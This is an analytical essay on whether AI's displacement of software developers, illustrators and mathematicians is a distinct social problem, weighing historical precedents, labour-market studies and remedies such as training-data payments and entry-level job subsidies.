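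Some creative workers are already acting on their expectations. About 10 percent of respondents to the Freelance League of Japan's survey had turned to sources of income outside creative work, nearly as many as had lost income to AI. In the Nikkei poll, 6 percent had decided to stop creative work or were thinking of closing their business. An illustrator who takes an office job because she expects her clients to leave has left the profession even though AI has not taken any of her commissions. Employers who cut staff before AI can do the work are also acting on expectations.

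Students have the most to lose from this decision because they have to choose years ahead. Suppose 100,000 people a year would normally start a computer science degree, and employers will need 80,000 of them four years later. If fear cuts the intake to 60,000, employers will be 20,000 short, and 20,000 people who would have had jobs will have studied something else unnecessarily. If employers need only 50,000, the drop was sensible, and 10,000 too many people still enrolled. Whether avoiding the degree harms students therefore depends on future demand, which nobody has a good record of forecasting.

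Hiring of young developers has already fallen, so school-leavers who avoid computing may be reacting to the present difficulty of getting hired rather than to a forecast. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking students who have just seen the latest hiring figures, and students who have just seen the latest AI demonstration, what they plan to study.

Falling enrolment would also make the employment statistics harder to interpret, but it has little effect on them for now. The first students who could choose a degree with ChatGPT in mind started in autumn 2023 and will finish a four-year course in 2027. A smaller intake therefore explains almost none of the decline in young developers up to June 2026, which must mainly reflect weaker demand from employers, students who changed subject midway and graduates who looked elsewhere. From 2027, a fall in the number of 23-year-old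 programmers could mean that firms want fewer of them or that fewer people trained. Starting pay would help distinguish the two explanations, since it should rise if graduates are scarce and stagnate if jobs are scarce.

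## Whether these professions face a distinct problem

The displacement of software engineers, artists and mathematicians would be a distinct social problem if it caused measurable harm, differed from earlier displacement in cause or form, and needed different remedies. The evidence of harm is fairly good for young developers and weaker for illustrators, and so far there is none for mathematicians.

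### What earlier displacement cost

Machines displaced skilled people long before computers. Handloom weavers mostly worked at home and earned by the piece, so no employer had to dismiss them. Merchants paid less and less for each length of cloth, and weavers worked longer hours to make up the difference. By the usual estimate, the number of handloom cotton weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to about 43,000 in 1850. A freelance illustrator whose clients now offer half the old fee is in a position much like the weavers'.

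The best-known measurements for employees come from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986. It compared people who left a firm in steep decline with people who stayed in their jobs, all of whom had spent at least six years with one firm. The leavers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left and dropped sharply when they lost the job. Several years later they were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have, which is $15,000 a year for someone who would otherwise have earned $60,000. Even people who found work at similar firms lost a lot.

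Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records up to 2006. Among long-serving men, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men who lost more earnings tended to have larger increases in mortality, and the result was not explained by firms dismissing their less healthy workers.

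Nobody can yet make these measurements for people displaced by generative AI, because ChatGPT is only four years old. Programmers should also lose less than long-serving steelworkers, because their skills are useful to thousands of firms, while much of the steelworkers' pay came from seniority with one employer. However, *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in US workers' earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills their old occupation now requires move to lower-paid ones. A developer who loses her job because AI has changed the work may therefore do worse than one whose employer ran out of money.

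The best comparison so far concerns graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI is initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they move into lower-paying sectors. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less, a gap that halved within five years and closed within ten. The early loss for graduates exposed to AI is therefore at least as large as a recession's and about half the size of the Pennsylvanians'. It is less clear whether this loss will fade, since recessions end and AI is unlikely to go away.

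The film industry in Los Angeles may be the closest parallel to a closed steelworks. Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, reports that shooting days there fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, and that about 41,000 film and television workers left the industry between 2022 and 2024. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers' losses depended heavily on the local job market, which is bad for people whose whole trade is leaving one city. But the 2023 strikes explain part of the fall, and many of these people are electricians and drivers whose work AI does not do.

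None of this evidence shows a loss per person larger than the one Pennsylvania's factory workers suffered. Anyone who argues that the three professions face something new therefore has to base the argument on the kind of loss rather than its size.

### Whether professionals get more attention

Some critics complain that journalists and politicians care about displacement now because it has reached people like themselves. US manufacturing lost more than 5 million jobs, about one in three, between 2000 and 2010. By comparison, the estimated shortfall of coders and the fall in creative-industry jobs total about 700,000, and AI caused only part of that.

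The complaint has some merit. People who write about the economy work in occupations exposed to AI, and some now write about their own replacement. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports an estimate by Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work. The council had a staff of roughly 35 in his time.

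Funding for education and training has also arrived early. RAISE US, a bipartisan non-profit, started in June with more than $500 million, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Meanwhile, workers without degrees are doing comparatively well. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) reports that the gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates has shrunk.

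Still, unequal attention reflects the observers' priorities, and an illustrator's lost income is no smaller because steelworkers' losses drew less attention. If the United States helped mill towns too late, that is a reason to act earlier this time and to extend the help to call-centre workers and receptionists, whose jobs AI also threatens.

### Fewer beginners, fewer experts

The best argument that these professions face a distinct problem starts from the fall in junior hiring. Most earlier displacement affected people who already had jobs. If AI mainly displaces beginners, a profession may keep its experts for now but have nobody to replace them when they retire. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has raised this question about economics.

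Firms may stop training beginners even when training is worthwhile overall. Suppose a junior developer costs $100,000 in her first year and does routine work worth $80,000, so training her costs the firm $20,000. Once trained, she will be worth $60,000 more than her pay, but there is an even chance that a rival hires her away first. The firm therefore expects to gain $30,000, and it hires her. If AI takes over most of the routine work and the work left for her is worth only $50,000, training her costs $50,000. That is less than the $60,000 she will eventually add but more than the $30,000 the firm expects to gain, so the firm doesn't hire her. Its rivals make the same calculation and don't hire beginners either.

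*On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses LinkedIn career histories to model this kind of dependence. Young workers tend to move into better-paid, less routine occupations within their first ten years, so a programming job is partly training for managing programmers. In the model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career path, presumably because experienced people become scarce and expensive. Gaur also finds that young people reduce this effect by choosing different careers at the start.

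An occupation that protects its members and takes on no beginners is not new. In 1974 the New York typesetters' union let newspapers computerise their work in exchange for lifetime jobs for existing members, and the trade died out as they retired. Beginners may also adapt better than anyone else. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied US telephone operators, most of them young women, whom AT&T replaced with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew, but women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

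Neither precedent fully addresses Sahm's argument, because the newspapers no longer needed typesetters of any age. The argument about successors applies only if AI does junior work while firms still need senior people to direct and check it, and only if that lasts for the roughly ten years it takes to become a senior engineer. If AI soon does the senior work too, firms will need fewer engineers and won't lack successors. The argument is therefore strongest as a warning about a period when AI can do only the junior work, and nobody knows how long that would last. It applies better to mathematics, where people may want human experts even if they don't need them, and where the usual way to become one is to spend years proving things.

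### Machines that learned from the workers

An image generator must be trained on millions of pictures, many of them by the illustrators it now competes with, whereas a power loom did not need the weavers' cloth. Few of those illustrators gave permission or were paid. Kyi and colleagues trace the usual demands for consent, credit and compensation through a series of lawsuits against AI companies. They also point out that US law, unlike the law in most other countries, gives creators no enforceable right to credit.

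Earlier workers sometimes helped make the machines that replaced them. In the 1940s engineers at General Electric built machine tools that recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape and played them back. Musicians made the records that replaced live bands on the radio and in bars. Their union stopped members from recording in 1942, and the strike ended when the record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians for free concerts. The slogan "consent, credit, compensation" is also older than generative AI. Kyi and colleagues note that Monica Boța-Moisin coined it in 2017 to protect Indigenous people's cultural property.

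But the machinist was being paid while the tape recorded the work, and the musicians knew they were making a record. Most illustrators learned only afterwards that their work had been used to train AI models. Their complaint is serious, and in that respect it is new.

This complaint, though, is about using work without permission, and only loosely about displacement. A company that licensed every picture in its training data could still take the same commissions from illustrators. The complaint also varies between professions. Most programmers' code belongs to their employers, and much of the rest carries open-source licences that allow reuse on certain conditions. Mathematicians publish proofs for other people to use, and expect credit in return.

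### Work as identity

Losing the central part of their work would hurt many mathematicians, and probably many illustrators and programmers, even if their pay were safe, so compensation would address only part of the harm.

But people in earlier trades were also proud of their work. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is largely about machinists and clerks whose jobs survived but came to require less skill. The Pennsylvania deaths suggest that losing a factory job could cause harm about as serious as any on record. Mortality rose more where earnings fell more, so lost earnings probably explain some of the effect, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

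The loss may be unusual in how often it comes without a dismissal. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects this across the economy. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he predicts more disruption within roles than between them, and thinks workers will often find it unpleasant. Most of that disruption would be task reallocation, which no count of displacement includes. It could still be the most common form of harm, which would make it a problem for office workers in general.

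### Work that benefits everyone

Mathematical understanding is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and it is hard to charge anyone for it. Markets produce too little of such goods, so the public could lose something even if every displaced mathematician found a well-paid job in another field.

There are early signs of this in neighbouring fields. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, found that activity on the programmers' site Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of less use. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic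 Policy Research (SIEPR), cites evidence that scientists who adopt AI publish more papers, but the range of topics narrows and they engage less with one another. It also cites evidence that less-skilled writers produce better stories with AI, but the stories resemble each other more.

AI adds to public knowledge, but it could also reduce the number of people who understand mathematics well enough to notice when a chatbot's explanation is wrong. A theorem is a public good whoever proves it, and more famous theorems have been proved in 2026 than in any recent year. A student can also ask a chatbot to explain a proof as many times as she likes.

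Even if that happens, it harms the public at large, and fixing it need not help displaced workers. A government could pay 500 people to study AI proofs and do nothing for the other mathematicians who want posts. The argument therefore does little to establish whether mathematicians' displacement is a distinct problem. It is a very good reason to pay some people to do mathematics, but governments accepted that reason long before AI.

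### Missing office jobs, or no effect at all

Looking only at these professions may also be too narrow, because the same thing could be happening to office workers generally. Two American estimates from this autumn seem to disagree on this. According to EconoTimes, a 14 October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

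In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report's main finding is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the country's growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers.

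| | Yale Budget Lab | Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Employment and unemployment against measures of AI use | White-collar jobs now against their 2005–2019 growth path |
| Result | No connection | About 31.9 million jobs, where the path predicts 33.4 million |
| Main weakness | Misses a slowdown that affects all office jobs alike | Counts every cause of a slowdown, including those unrelated to AI |

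Both results can come from the same figures. Suppose two office occupations had a million jobs each in 2019 and would each have reached 1.1 million by now on their old trends. Workers in one use AI all day, and workers in the other hardly use it. Employers slow hiring in both, and each now has 1.05 million jobs. Together the occupations are 100,000 jobs below trend, but comparing them with each other shows no effect of AI.

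The common cause could be high interest rates or employers still reversing their pandemic hiring, both of which the Burning Glass researchers mention. It could also be AI, if managers expect it to change all office work and have stopped hiring everywhere.

The mix of occupations is also a crude measure of a change this small. If 1.5 million people in an economy of about 160 million workers are in different occupations, that is less than 1 percent of the workforce, and ordinary economic changes over several years could easily hide it.

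The shortfall depends on the assumed trend in white-collar jobs. It is about 4.5 percent, built up over nearly seven years, so it would disappear if growth in those jobs was going to be about 0.7 percentage points a year lower than before anyway. An ageing population could explain some of that slowdown, but not the growth in other jobs. Another figure in the report partly avoids this problem. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. That is consistent with the payroll records, but the fall is modest.

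Figures for the overall job market are little help in choosing between the two readings, because people whom office employers never hired will mostly have found something else to do. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), and employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

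Studies of unemployment also disagree. Kaymak (2026), in the Cleveland Fed paper *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find work, not because they are losing jobs faster. SIEPR's review uses a different exposure score and finds that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among this summer's graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. That is compatible with the 13 percent loss of earnings in the Census Bureau paper, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as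 employed.

The 1.5 million figure is useful for measuring how much office hiring has slowed, but it is a poor measure of AI's effect. If AI turns out to be responsible for a large part of the slowdown, engineers and designers would be early cases of something that is also happening to accountants and administrators. The problem would then be distinct because people lose work by never being hired, rather than because of the professions affected.

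### Whom existing help misses

Most existing help depends on a past job, so it has the same gap as the official count of displaced workers. This includes unemployment insurance and wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

| Remedy | Laid-off developer | Graduate never hired | Freelance illustrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Yes, in a large layoff | No | No |
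| Unemployment insurance | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Wage insurance | Yes | No | Hard to calculate |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can live meanwhile |
| Payment for training data | Only for code she owns | Little or nothing | Yes, in proportion to past work |
| Support for entry-level posts | No | Yes | No |

The United States temporarily filled this gap during the pandemic by paying unemployment benefits to self-employed people, through a programme that ended in 2021. The programme was easy to justify because everyone knew why the work had stopped, which is rarely clear with AI. Another programme, which stopped taking new groups in 2022, offered retraining and longer benefits to workers who lost jobs to imports, if the government certified that trade was the cause. A similar programme for AI would require proof that AI caused the job loss, and employers in New York hardly ever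 report this on a form that asks about it.

Helping people regardless of why they lost work avoids the problem of proving that AI was the cause. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) makes the related point that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for failing to help workers now. From 2022, Ireland paid 2,000 artists, chosen by lottery, €325 a week for three years, whether or not they had lost any work. The scheme reaches people whom unemployment insurance misses, but a lottery can leave out the illustrator who lost the most.

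Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, would go further. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to aim for full employment, using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. That would help a graduate whom no software firm will hire, since the help would not depend on her work history, but it would not give her the career she trained for. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that Washington will deal with AI's threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Her group works mainly with states and employers.

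### Paying for training data

Paying for training data would partly address the complaint about consent, but it would do much less for lost income. Suppose an AI company split $1 billion a year equally across 2 billion training pictures. At 50 cents a picture, an illustrator with 500 pictures in the collection would get $250 a year. Many of the British illustrators who reported losing work to AI put their loss at more than ten times that.

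The money would also go to the wrong people as compensation for displacement. Those who had published most would receive the most, including a hobbyist with 20,000 holiday photographs, while a student who had not yet published anything would receive nothing. Recent law has not linked payment to displacement either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a case over its use of pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

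The musicians' fund of the 1940s suggests a better design. It collected money from recording and spent it on musicians who needed work, without asking whose playing was on which record. A levy on image generators could pay for commissions in the same way. The musicians won their fund by refusing to record, but illustrators have less bargaining power because their pictures are already in the training data. Freelancers who jointly refuse work or set prices can also violate US antitrust law. This is one reason illustrators have no equivalent of the limits on AI that Hollywood's screenwriters, who are unionized employees, won in their 2023 contract.

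### Supporting first jobs

Support for entry-level jobs targets the problem that looks most distinctive. In the example of the junior developer, the firm would lose about $20,000 by training her, so a slightly larger subsidy would get her hired, and other employers would share the benefit. But the firm would also claim the subsidy for beginners it was going to hire anyway. If employers already hire 100,000 beginners and a $20,000 subsidy adds 10,000 more, the government pays $2.2 billion, or $220,000 for each extra job. Paying only for hires above last year's number would cost less, though growing firms would still be paid for hires they would have made anyway.

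Apprenticeships address the same problem by making beginners cheaper to train. Bay (2026), in *How to Expand Degree Apprenticeships*, describes a New America report with 14 recommendations for programmes in which students earn a degree while doing paid work. A student who graduates with three years of supervised work looks more like the experienced engineers whom firms using AI still hire. But an employer must still be willing to take the apprentice, and may need a subsidy to do so if AI has left little useful work for her.

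Early-career jobs are easiest to protect in mathematics, because public bodies and foundations already pay for many of them. A funder worried about training the next generation of mathematicians could require grant holders to spend a fixed share of their money on postdocs and students, so that it could not go to computing costs instead. The funder could do this next year, without waiting for the employment data.
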